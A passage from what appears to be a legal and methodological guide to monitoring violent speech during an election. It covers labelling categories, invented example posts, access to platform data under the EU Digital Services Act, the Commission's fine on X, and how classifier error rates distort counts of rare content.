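| Likelihood of harm | No | Evidence about the audience, its means and its plans |

It seems better for the classifier to use only the text of each post than to collect more data about its author. Follower counts would give some idea of influence, and older posts might reveal intent, but collecting them would mean building the kind of profile that makes a dashboard most intrusive. The chart should be labelled "posts that appear to call for or threaten violence", without the words "illegal" or "extremist". If somebody proposes to act on a particular post, a person can then look into missing factors such as influence and intent for that post alone.

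The guide can include three questions for labellers. Does the post point to a person, group or place? Does it urge, threaten or announce physical violence against that target? Is the author speaking for themselves, or reporting what someone else said? The second question should exclude insults and demands to sack, prosecute or vote out an official. The third applies the idea behind the journalism exception.

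The answers lead to one of four labels: *apparent call or threat*, *report or quotation*, *unclear*, or *none*. Extreme but lawful opinions receive the label *none*, as ordinary criticism does, because the operator has no reason to count them separately. The voter's suggestion that "we should all pay the electoral office a visit" is *unclear*. It has a target, but the visit could be a protest, and nothing in the post shows whether it is. The operator should keep unclear posts out of the main count and publish their number beside it.

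Violent wishes are the hardest to classify. Mr Terentyev wrote that burning a police officer would be nice, but he did not tell anyone to do it. Treating such wishes as calls to violence would make the dashboard count speech that the Strasbourg court protected, while ignoring them would make it miss indirect incitement, which the court has allowed states to punish. Labelling them *unclear* is a compromise, and the operator should acknowledge that it probably makes the main count too low.

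Labellers also need to know the country well. UNHCR's *Hate speech severity assessment*, a scale that the UN refugee agency derived from the Rabat test, stresses that the assessor must deeply understand the language, culture and politics. For an election, labellers need to know the candidates' nicknames and the local slogans, and they need separate examples for each language. Two people should label each post independently, because their disagreements will show where the instructions are vague and may expose biases about particular dialects.

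#### Three invented posts

The first post reads: "We're burning down the electoral office on Friday with the clerks inside. Bring petrol." The author identifies a target, announces violence and asks others to join in, so the label is *apparent call or threat*. The labeller does not need to decide whether the author is serious, although a prosecutor would, and would want to know whether the author has followers, has bought petrol or is making a tasteless joke among friends. A human reviewer should still see the post quickly, since waiting for proof of intent could be dangerous.

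The second comes from a local newspaper: "Police are investigating a post that said 'We're burning down the electoral office on Friday with the clerks inside. Bring petrol.' The office will open as normal." The newspaper repeats the threat word for word to inform readers, without endorsing it, so the label is *report or quotation*. A classifier that relies mainly on violent phrases will give the two posts similar scores. If 300 people then share the newspaper's report, the dashboard could show 302 calls to violence when there was only one. However, a post does not qualify for this label just because it claims to be reporting. Someone who writes "I hear we're burning down the electoral office on Friday, bring petrol, just reporting!" is probably spreading the threat, and labellers should treat the post as a threat.

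The third post reads: "Closing half the polling stations in the east is a disgrace. The minister is a lying crook and the electoral office should be torn down and rebuilt from scratch." It has a target, and a crude keyword list would catch "torn down". But the post as a whole demands the reform of an institution, so its label is *none*. The label would stay the same if the post included Mr Miladze's swearing. The minister might be able to sue over "lying crook", but the dashboard does not measure defamation. Labelled examples should include plenty of posts like this, or the classifier may treat anger about the electoral office as a sign of violence in itself.

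### How the category can widen

Even a careful definition can stop limiting what is counted once a monitoring system is running. Prevent is the British government's scheme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism, and the Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, a body linked to the Home Office, checks how it works. *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026) describes documents about the unit that the campaign group Rights & Security International obtained. The unit logged 77 "observations" about critics of the scheme between March 2024 and February 2025.

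Most of these came from X, but the unit also logged articles from the Guardian and the Telegraph. Some posts were from or about organisations, including Hope Not Hate, which campaigns against the far right, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. *UK government keeps list of people, groups who criticize their policies online* (2026), an article in the partisan American outlet Human Events, quotes a post that it presents as one of the 77. The poster complained that Prevent training covered only the far right and left and omitted Islamist extremism. If the post is genuine, it is criticism of a policy, much like the third invented post.

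The unit may have had an innocent reason for collecting the posts. It filed them as "open-source complaints" and tried to verify the claims, and a body that checks standards has good reason to find out what people think is going wrong. Seventy-seven entries in a year is also a very small number. But someone who posts criticism of a government scheme on X has not submitted a complaint to it, and the unit could have recorded the criticism without recording who made it. It is unknown whether the unit used automated tools to find the posts, or what it did with them beyond trying to verify the claims. The Home Office at first refused to release the information and did so only after the group appealed to the Information Commissioner. The group's press release does not include a response from the Home Office.

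The case is therefore weak evidence about automated dashboards, but it illustrates how a body set up in connection with extremism can end up keeping records on people who merely criticise its work. The same could happen with the regulator's dashboard through a series of reasonable-sounding changes. After a tense week, staff might ask labellers to include posts that "encourage hostility" to the electoral office, because hostility can come before violence. Later they might add false claims about the count, because those cause hostility. The list would then include the third invented post and the voter's post, even though nobody had decided to monitor critics of the electoral office.

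The operator can make such changes harder by publishing the labelling guide before the campaign starts and by dating and explaining every revision. If the definition changes, staff should relabel a sample of earlier posts under the new rules. Otherwise, the trend line may rise only because the definition has become broader. The guide should also state that criticism of the operator or its funder is never a reason to flag a post.

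## Getting data under the Digital Services Act

Once the operator has decided what to count, it has to find the data. Collecting a million posts a week is intrusive, and the operator can answer some questions about violent speech in an election without doing so. The DSA makes platforms publish figures about the content they remove, and these contain no voters' names. It also gives some researchers access to the posts themselves, and a smaller group access to platforms' internal data. An operator should start with the published figures and ask for more only when it can't answer its question with them.

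### Published figures on moderation

Under Article 15 of the DSA, platforms and most other intermediaries must report at least once a year on how they moderate content, though small companies are exempt. They must give the number of orders from authorities and notices from users, sorted by type of illegal content, and the median time they took to act. Article 24 adds figures on disputes and suspended accounts. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report every six months and describe the moderators they employ for each official EU language. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect the figures for a common template, which should make their reports easier to compare.

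The error rates are probably the most useful part for anyone building a classifier. A platform that moderates automatically must publish indicators of its software's accuracy and possible rate of error, and a very large platform must break them down by language. The Act doesn't prescribe a formula, so a company could, for instance, divide the number of automated removals it later reversed by the total number of automated removals. This gives a rough idea of precision, although it leaves out wrongly removed posts whose authors never complained. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody has counted the violent posts that the software missed. An overall rate may also depend mostly on spam, which is much easier to recognise than a veiled threat against an electoral office.

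When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, Article 17 usually requires it to send the user a *statement of reasons*. Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission, which publishes them in the DSA Transparency Database. The Commission's research service runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies platforms' algorithms. The centre's *FAQs* (2025) describe the database as almost real-time, with a dashboard, a research API and software for analysing the entries.

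An entry gives a broad category, such as illegal or harmful speech, and shows whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms. It also records whether software found the post and whether software made the decision. It does not include the post, so nobody outside the company can check whether a "violent" post was a threat, a news report or a joke. Because platforms overwhelmingly cite their own terms, the entries are a poor measure of how much speech was illegal.

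Researchers found other gaps soon after the database opened in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks in the EU submitted in its first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, especially X's, which was the worst of the eight. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gave platforms wide discretion over what to disclose. The Commission has since revised the reporting format, which may have fixed some of these faults.

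Even with a better format, the database's main limitation would still be that it counts the actions platforms took on content, not the amount of content. If entries for violent speech double in the week of the vote, people may be posting more threats, or the platform may have lowered its threshold for acting on posts. The newsroom could reasonably ask the platform to explain the change, but it shouldn't publish the entries as a chart of incitement.

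### What platforms report about their own risks

Article 42 also requires very large platforms to publish their yearly systemic-risk assessments under Article 34, the measures they took in response under Article 35, and an independent audit, all with confidential information removed. Child safety is the main topic of this year's documents, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). Some companies had not published theirs by the start of December.

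The reports can contain impressive numbers that are hard to interpret. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic content on the platform. A count of removed threats is also hard to interpret if the platform doesn't estimate how many it missed.

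An auditor may be more critical than the company it audits. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit is therefore worth reading alongside the company's own assessment, especially on elections, where a company has an obvious interest in describing its measures as adequate.

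Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a free library that lets people search the reports with an AI assistant and see the page each passage came from. The search matches exact words, so a search for "incitement" could miss a passage about "calls to violence". The reports are useful mainly for finding out what a platform has promised. If a company reports that it removes most threats against election staff within a day, a dashboard can be designed to test that. The reports do not establish whether a platform is safe, and they come out too slowly to support a weekly trend line.

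### Who can get more than the published figures

Article 40 of the DSA provides three routes to data held by very large platforms and search engines. It places no duties on smaller platforms, even those that extremists use heavily.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Regulators' access, Article 40(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Researchers independent of commercial interests | The same, if they belong to a research organisation | The Commission and the coordinator in the platform's home country |
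| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the platform's home country | The authority that makes the request |
| Permitted purpose | Research that helps to understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, and research on measures against those risks | Checking compliance with the DSA |
| Publication | Not required | Results must be free to the public | Professional secrecy applies |
| Journalists | Possibly | Only as members of a research organisation | No |

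### Public data for researchers

For years researchers relied on tools that platforms offered voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later. Article 40(12) instead gives researchers a legal right to data already visible on the platform, in real time where technically possible.

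Applicants must disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and protect personal information, and explain why they need the particular data and for how long. The platform decides on the application. A researcher who thinks a refusal was wrong can report it to a Digital Services Coordinator or the Commission, but the Commission looks for patterns of non-compliance and does not give an opinion on individual cases.

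The European Commission interpreted these conditions fairly generously in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X. Applicants don't need to belong to an institution or live in the EU, as long as their research helps to explain risks there. They don't need to publish. They may use the data only for research, which includes exploratory work, such as preparing a request for non-public data, but excludes training a commercial AI model. X had encouraged one applicant to narrow a disinformation study to a particular event, and the Commission replied that risks to public debate are not confined to specific periods. On that reasoning, a university team could begin collecting posts well before the campaign to find out what a normal week looks like.

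It is less clear whether journalists qualify. Article 40(12) does not exclude them by name, and a reporter at a non-profit investigative outlet who studies threats throughout an election could make a good case. A newspaper that sells subscriptions would find it harder to show that it is independent of commercial interests and will use the data solely for research. The journalism exemption in data protection law doesn't help, because it relieves the newspaper of some duties but doesn't give it a right to anyone else's data.

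### The X decision

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. It objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to the treatment of researchers. Republicans in the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026, so the Commission's reasoning is available in unusual detail.

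Article 40(12) began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. Until 9 November 2023, researchers could get the data only by paying for it. X then offered free access to researchers it approved, but by 8 May 2024 it had approved only 4.7% of the applications it had decided on. It had rejected the other 243, which implies around a dozen approvals. It rejected 123 of these 243 because the proposed use did not appear to be solely for research on systemic risks in the EU.

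A low approval rate does not prove that X broke the law, because many of the applications might have been poor. X argued that the Commission had found, at most, a few isolated errors. X's grounds for refusing applications are stronger evidence of a breach than the approval rate. X told some applicants that it was rejecting them because their organisations were outside the EU, a condition that Article 40(12) does not contain. The Commission also found in X's internal documents that, in one case, staff had not written down any arguments before sending a standard refusal. Marsh and Seiling note that X mentioned only three employees working on applications, all part-time.

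X let the approved researchers collect one million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had allowed. The election dashboard would use up that allowance in its first week. X argued that other platforms set tighter limits, but the Commission held that researchers are entitled to whatever volume their project needs, provided it is proportionate. One researcher had asked X for a larger quota and was apparently still waiting months later. The Commission did accept that X's standard six months of access was not in itself a breach.

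X's general defence was that the provisions are vague and that the Commission had given no guidance on them. This has some merit, since platforms, researchers and regulators were all working out the meaning of a new law, but it hardly explains why X spent months without any defined process for handling applications. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

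#### The action plan

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. Under the plan, X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop prohibiting them from scraping public data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). An outside auditor will check the changes.

The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had advised in June that the plan was insufficient, mainly because the proposed audit had weaknesses. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit the audit. A team planning to collect posts from X in the meantime should not assume that the new terms are already working.

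#### The court challenges

X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to join the two cases on their side. The objections in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) are mostly about jurisdiction. The department objects that the Commission treated Mr Musk personally, and American companies of his unrelated to X, as part of the "provider" responsible for the service. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that the EU has a "sovereign right" to legislate to protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

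These American objections do not concern researchers' rights. If the court annulled the decision only because the Commission had addressed it to the wrong companies, the Commission could use the same reading of Article 40(12) in a new decision. The court might also reject the reading itself. Until the court rules, researchers can cite the decision as the main enforcer's view, but not as settled law.

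Researchers have also sued X themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit based in Berlin, wanted public data about Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025. On 6 February the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide access until shortly after the vote. X contested the order, and in May, almost three months after the election, the court ruled against the group because it had not shown enough urgency for an emergency order. The case suggests that groups expecting a refusal should apply early and go to court promptly. It did not settle whether individuals can enforce the DSA, and Peers wrote in October 2026 that EU case law had not yet clarified this.

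### When scraping is lawful

Scraping means using software to copy what a website displays, without going through the platform's API. It can capture things the API leaves out. X admitted that its API did not cover everything publicly visible. Researchers who want to know what an algorithm recommends to a new user also have to observe what the site shows.

X's terms ban scraping without its written consent. The European Commission decided that X could not enforce such a ban against researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(12). The Commission relied on the DSA's preamble, under which platforms should not prevent these researchers from using publicly accessible data. X said it would consider requests for permission, but the Commission replied that making researchers ask first would itself be an undue delay.

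The decision opens X only to eligible researchers. X had warned that indiscriminate scraping would let in companies like Clearview, which built a facial recognition service from photographs copied from the web. The Commission answered that platforms may still protect themselves against illegitimate commercial and state actors, and may use technical checks to identify scrapers who do not qualify. Marsh and Seiling explain that in practice a researcher can start without permission but may get blocked, and would then have to convince the platform that they are eligible. They add that X has sued researchers aggressively over data access, which may deter a small team even if the team would win in court.

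A platform may still be able to enforce its terms against people who fall outside Article 40(12). In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU held that EU database law does not stop a website from using a contract to restrict the copying of data that the law does not protect. National law determines whether someone who reads a page without an account has agreed to a contract. A commercial newsroom that scrapes X therefore takes a legal risk that varies by country, and should get legal advice first.

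Researchers who are entitled to scrape still have the GDPR duties that EU DisinfoLab failed to meet. The regulator is in the weakest position, because running a classifier does not make it a researcher and a platform's promise to tolerate scraping could not make up for a gap in the regulator's legal mandate.

### Non-public data for vetted researchers

A dashboard that collects only public posts misses threats that platforms delete first, so its count of violent speech can fall because moderation improved. Public view counts also give little information about who saw a post. Platforms hold records of deleted posts and of who saw posts, and Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request them.

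*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Researchers can request, for example, archives of moderated content, the results of tests on new features, and records of what individual users saw and did. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that the catalogues omit. If the same data is available elsewhere, researchers must explain why that source is inadequate.

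#### The procedure

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which excludes a newsroom acting alone, and must promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply through an online portal that opened in October 2025. They can submit the application to the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most of the large social networks, that is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

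The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a *reasoned request* that sets the date and conditions of access. It can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system that logs what they do and lets them analyse the data without taking it away. It also publishes a summary of the request on the portal.

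The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. Commercial concerns alone do not justify an automatic refusal, though they may lead to stricter conditions. The coordinator has another 15 days to respond. If the platform still disagrees, it can propose mediation, which is voluntary for the coordinator and can take up to 65 working days from the coordinator's response.

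These periods add up to more than seven months, even if the coordinator never needs extra time. A team that applied when an election was called would probably still be waiting when the new government took office. This route therefore suits studies of past elections much better than a dashboard updated weekly during a campaign.

#### An early refusal

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi, who had also worked on Kaushal's study of the Transparency Database, describe what happened to one of the first applications. They and a colleague wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not supply reliably, and for non-public material, including reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators.

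The three researchers applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. In February 2026 the Irish coordinator rejected their application on five of seven points. Among other things, it found that they had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames they requested, shown that they could keep the data secure, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal information. It also found that they had not proved they were eligible researchers, although all three worked at Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

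Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They had prepared the application like a request for research funding, but it was a legal procedure whose outcome could be challenged in court. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. They also regret applying before the coordinators had published guidance. Their account covers one application to one authority in the first months of a new system, so it can't show how strict the coordinators will be once applicants know what to send.

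By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, most of them for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official who said no researcher had yet obtained access, but national regulators were getting closer to granting it. Applicants can look on the portal for approved requests, which would show them what successful applications asked for.

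### What regulators can demand

Under Article 40(1), the Commission, or the coordinator in the country where the platform is established, can order a very large platform to provide the data needed to check whether it complies with the DSA. They don't have to assess an application or involve an outside committee. Under Article 40(3), they can also make the platform explain how its algorithms work, including the ones that recommend posts.

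Under Article 40(2), the authorities may use the data only to monitor and assess compliance, and they must take account of users' personal data and companies' trade secrets. A file of threats that a platform failed to remove could help them assess compliance, but using the data to find out which voters are angry with the electoral office would be unlawful.

A coordinator in an EU country other than the one where the platform is established cannot use Article 40(1) itself. If the regulator in the running example wants data from a platform established in Ireland, it has to ask the Irish coordinator or the Commission for help. The delay may be frustrating in the last week of a campaign, but this step has some value for voters because a second authority can ask why the regulator wants the data.

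### The dispute over wider access

One reason to widen access to platform data is that platforms mostly assess themselves. Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on access to platform data, asks who will be able to check independently whether new safety measures are working. Published risk reports cannot settle that. The public data is also not especially secret. According to Marsh and Seiling, anyone willing to pay X at least $5,000 a month could get the same access that X offered approved researchers. It is hard to defend a system in which a sociologist without funding can't study an election using data that a marketing company can buy.

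The privacy objection is that researchers can lose or misuse data as easily as anyone else. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed it to a political consultancy. The objection is much stronger for individual viewing histories than for public posts, because a record of everything a voter watched may reveal more than anything the voter chose to write. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept this despite their own rejection, and write that they would be disappointed if access to such sensitive data came without strict safeguards.

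Data protection authorities treat privacy and platform oversight as compatible. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) point out that harm to privacy is one of the systemic risks platforms must manage, and that collecting less data can help reduce such risks. A platform that identifies a systemic risk will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. A research team that wants data about the same risk should expect questions about its own assessment.

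The censorship objection comes mainly from American politicians. The House Republicans who released the X decision presented it as a secret censorship decision. That is wrong about the part on researchers, because Article 40 requires platforms to share data and does not require them to remove any posts. The DSA also lists freedom of expression among the things platforms can put at risk, so researchers can use the same data to show that a platform deleted lawful criticism.

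A narrower version of the objection that deserves more attention is that a badly defined research category could lead to the removal of lawful speech without any authority ordering it. The preamble to the delegated regulation describes researchers' findings as potentially valuable input for enforcing the DSA. If a study finds that a platform left thousands of "extremist" posts online, the Commission may press the platform to act, and the platform may respond by deleting anything that looks similar. This risk is a reason to publish definitions and error rates with the findings, but it does not justify keeping the data from researchers, who are among the few people able to discover such removals.

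### Sources for the election dashboard

The newsroom should begin with the platforms' transparency reports and audits, which can support a story about how much moderation each platform does in the country's language. To get the posts themselves, it can realistically either pay for an API, after checking that the terms allow the newsroom's use, or work with a university or non-profit group that qualifies under Article 40(12). In a partnership, the researchers should keep the posts and give the newsroom totals and methods, because X's developer agreement bars researchers from passing the data to people outside their organisation who are not needed for the research. Reporters can use the public site to look up any post they want to quote.

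The number of posts collected matters for data access as well as privacy. A random sample of 50,000 posts a week comes to a little over 200,000 a month, well within X's standard allowance for approved researchers, while the full million a week would need special permission. The Commission says TikTok's research API allows up to 100,000 records a day, which is also too few to supply a million a week. The team has to draw the sample at random and should record how it did so. Random sampling is difficult if the API returns the most popular posts first.

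If the regulator's task is to supervise platforms, it can use their transparency reports and ask the Irish coordinator or the Commission to obtain figures on reported threats that the platform left online. It can also request a small sample of posts, without authors' names, to check those figures. It could fund an independent university study, but the researchers would have to disclose the funding when they apply for data. The regulator should not use the study to obtain posts that it has no power to collect itself. If the university's classifier flags the voter's remark about visiting the electoral office, the researchers can include it in their statistics, but the research purpose does not cover sending the voter's name to the regulator.

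## Measuring the classifier's errors

A classifier's accuracy affects whether its use is lawful. Under the suitability test, a measure must be able to achieve its aim, and a tool cannot do that if it doesn't measure what its operator claims. If most of the posts in the regulator's count of incitement are angry but peaceful, the count mostly measures anger, and the regulator can hardly justify collecting a million posts a week for that purpose. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case about software that screens air passengers, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated false matches as something that can limit a system's suitability. Errors also matter to individuals, because data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

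### From error rates to wrong flags

Suppose that 5,000 of the million election posts (0.5%) incite violence and the other 995,000 do not. A classifier with a recall of 90% flags 4,500 of the inciting posts and misses 500. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,900 of the other posts. The dashboard then shows 24,400 flags, of which 4,500 are right, so the classifier's precision is 18%. Most flags are wrong because the other posts outnumber the inciting ones by 199 to 1.

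The operator can raise the threshold so that the classifier flags only the posts it scores highest:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Inciting posts flagged | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Inciting posts missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Other posts flagged | 19,900 | 995 |
| Precision | 18% | 75% |

The strict threshold makes the flags four times as reliable, but the classifier misses 2,000 inciting posts instead of 500. Whether mistaken flags or missed posts are tolerable depends on what the operator does with the flags.

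Vendors often quote a classifier's accuracy, the share of all posts it sorts correctly. At the lenient threshold this is 98%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

Precision figures from test sets can mislead just as badly. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services that score text for hate or toxicity, using four English datasets. On a set of online comments, half of them toxic, Amazon's service did best, with a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 7.5%, so roughly 92% of its flags were right. On the election posts, the same error rates would produce 4,595 right flags and 74,625 wrong ones, a precision of under 6%. The drop comes entirely from the lower prevalence in the election posts. These figures are not a forecast, because Amazon's service doesn't look for incitement and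 an operator could raise its threshold.

### Correcting the total

An operator who knows the error rates can work back from the number of flags to the number of inciting posts. The flagged share of all posts is the recall times the prevalence, plus the false positive rate times the share of posts outside the category. Solving for prevalence gives:

> prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

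At the lenient threshold, the dashboard flags 2.44% of posts. Subtracting 2 from 2.44 and dividing by 88 gives the true figure, 0.5%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade text, and *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it under the name "adjusted count method".

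The correction works for totals because it requires knowing only how many flags are wrong, not which ones. It therefore can't clear an individual post, such as the voter's remark about visiting the electoral office, which scored 0.83 and stays on the list. From the flag alone, a reader can infer only that about 18% of flagged posts incite violence.

Even for totals, the estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the operator believes that the false positive rate is 1.8% when it is really 2%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.73%, almost 50% above the true figure. If the operator believes it is 2.2%, the formula gives 0.27%. An error of 0.2 percentage points matters this much because the formula subtracts one small number from another that is only slightly larger. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also concludes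 that the false positive rate is the main source of bias for rare kinds of content in general.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a worked example of how easily this problem can undermine a small validation study. The researchers tested a language model on 94 negative cases and it got three wrong, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so they had to report zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of the material. With that estimate, the election dashboard's 2.44% would also become zero, and the chart would omit 5,000 inciting posts. The formula also cannot help when a classifier flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on AI agents reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

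The strict threshold is much safer for estimating totals, even though its recall is lower. Underestimating its false positive rate by the same proportion, as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, raises the estimated prevalence only from 0.50% to 0.52%. Errors in recall matter more at this threshold. An operator who believed recall was 50% when it was really 60% would report a prevalence of 0.60%.

Uncorrected trend lines also hide real changes. If incitement doubled to 1% of posts, the flagged share at the lenient threshold would rise only from 2.44% to 2.88%, because the number of wrong flags would hardly change. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a similar effect. It used a language model to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings, and the main differences between cities grew once it corrected for the model's errors.

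The correction assumes constant error rates, but they may change during an election. Suppose 2,000 people share a newspaper's report of a threat and the classifier flags every copy. The flagged share rises to 2.64%, and an operator who still uses a false positive rate of 2% will report a prevalence of 0.73%. The chart would show incitement rising by almost half that week, even though nobody had made an additional threat.

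### When errors differ between groups

Suppose the country has two main languages, and 0.5% of the posts in each incite violence. Recall is 90% in both, but the false positive rate is 2% in the first language and 4% in the second. The dashboard flags 2.44% of posts in the first and 4.43% in the second, so speakers of the second language appear 1.8 times as extreme.

Correcting both languages with an average false positive rate of 3% makes the comparison worse. The estimated prevalence becomes negative for the first language, which the operator would presumably show as zero, and 1.6% for the second. Only correcting each language with its own rate recovers 0.5% for both. An operator who hasn't measured these rates shouldn't publish the comparison, given the risk of group discrimination that the EDPS saw in the asylum office's reports.

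### What recent tests have found

Tests published since late 2024 show where such differences come from, but many used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The strongest current models probably make fewer mistakes, although an operator who scores a million posts a week may well choose a smaller, cheaper model. The results are most useful as a list of faults to look for.

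#### Ordinary posts are harder than test sets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three people labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, close to the prevalence in the election example.

The researchers then tested publicly available classifiers, two small language models and Google's Perspective API. They measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all possible thresholds. Average precision was 87.2% on sentences written to test known weaknesses, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The best classifier for each language reached 38% in French, 19% in German, 10% in English and 6.5% in Turkish, so a result in one European language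 is a poor guide to results in another. These figures are fairly uncertain because each sample contained only 31 to 430 hateful tweets.

The classifiers sometimes mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. The classifiers also missed a disproportionate share of political hate in ten of the twelve samples, which is worrying for an election dashboard. Political hate made up as much as two-thirds of the hate in German tweets, but academic datasets contain relatively little of it.

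Errors are even harder to measure for extremism, because the result also depends on the definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, had four language models search 200,000 English documents from an AI training dataset, using three published definitions of extremism. The number of flagged documents ranged from 195 to 1,356. An expert in extremist speech then read 30 documents that one of these models had flagged and a second model, used as a check, had also flagged. Ten were extremist, six were hate speech without an extremist narrative and four were news articles. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a flag is right. The researchers had no convincing way to estimate how many extremist documents the models missed, so they presented their figures as a lower bound.

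#### Dialect and reclaimed words

People sometimes use a slur for their own group with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 English posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled the posts. The systems' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

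Adding an explanation to the prompt had limited benefit. When the researchers told the model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its score rose the most of any system, but it had simply become more lenient about all the posts, including the derogatory ones. An operator who writes "do not flag quotations or jokes" into a prompt should check for the same effect.

Dialect can affect how a model judges text, even when the text contains no slurs. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were 4% less accurate on average on African American Language than on mainstream white American English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), all ten language models tested associated speakers of African American English with negative adjectives when the question was about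 a roommate. The models came from several parts of the world, so choosing a European one would not avoid the problem. Neither study tested classifiers for violent speech. Their results for American dialects cannot give an error rate for Austrian German or Belgian French, but they do give an operator a good reason to measure one.

#### Quotation, irony and coded language

Some of the high-scoring but harmless tweets in *HateDay* quoted hateful remarks, for instance to ask who had made them. Hartmann and colleagues likewise found that commercial services flagged too much counter-speech (posts that challenge hate). Classifiers can also miss abuse. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested older kinds of classifier on 72 pairs of mixed Hindi and English posts. In each pair, one person used a misogynistic slur and another condemned the same slur. The best classifier flagged none of the condemnations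 but missed 14 of the 72 abusive posts.

As far as the tests show, irony mostly causes classifiers to miss hateful posts. Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services on two datasets of implicit hate, which includes sarcasm, stereotypes and metaphors. On one dataset, the services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful texts. The researchers didn't report irony separately, so an operator who wants a figure for it will have to include ironic posts in its own test.

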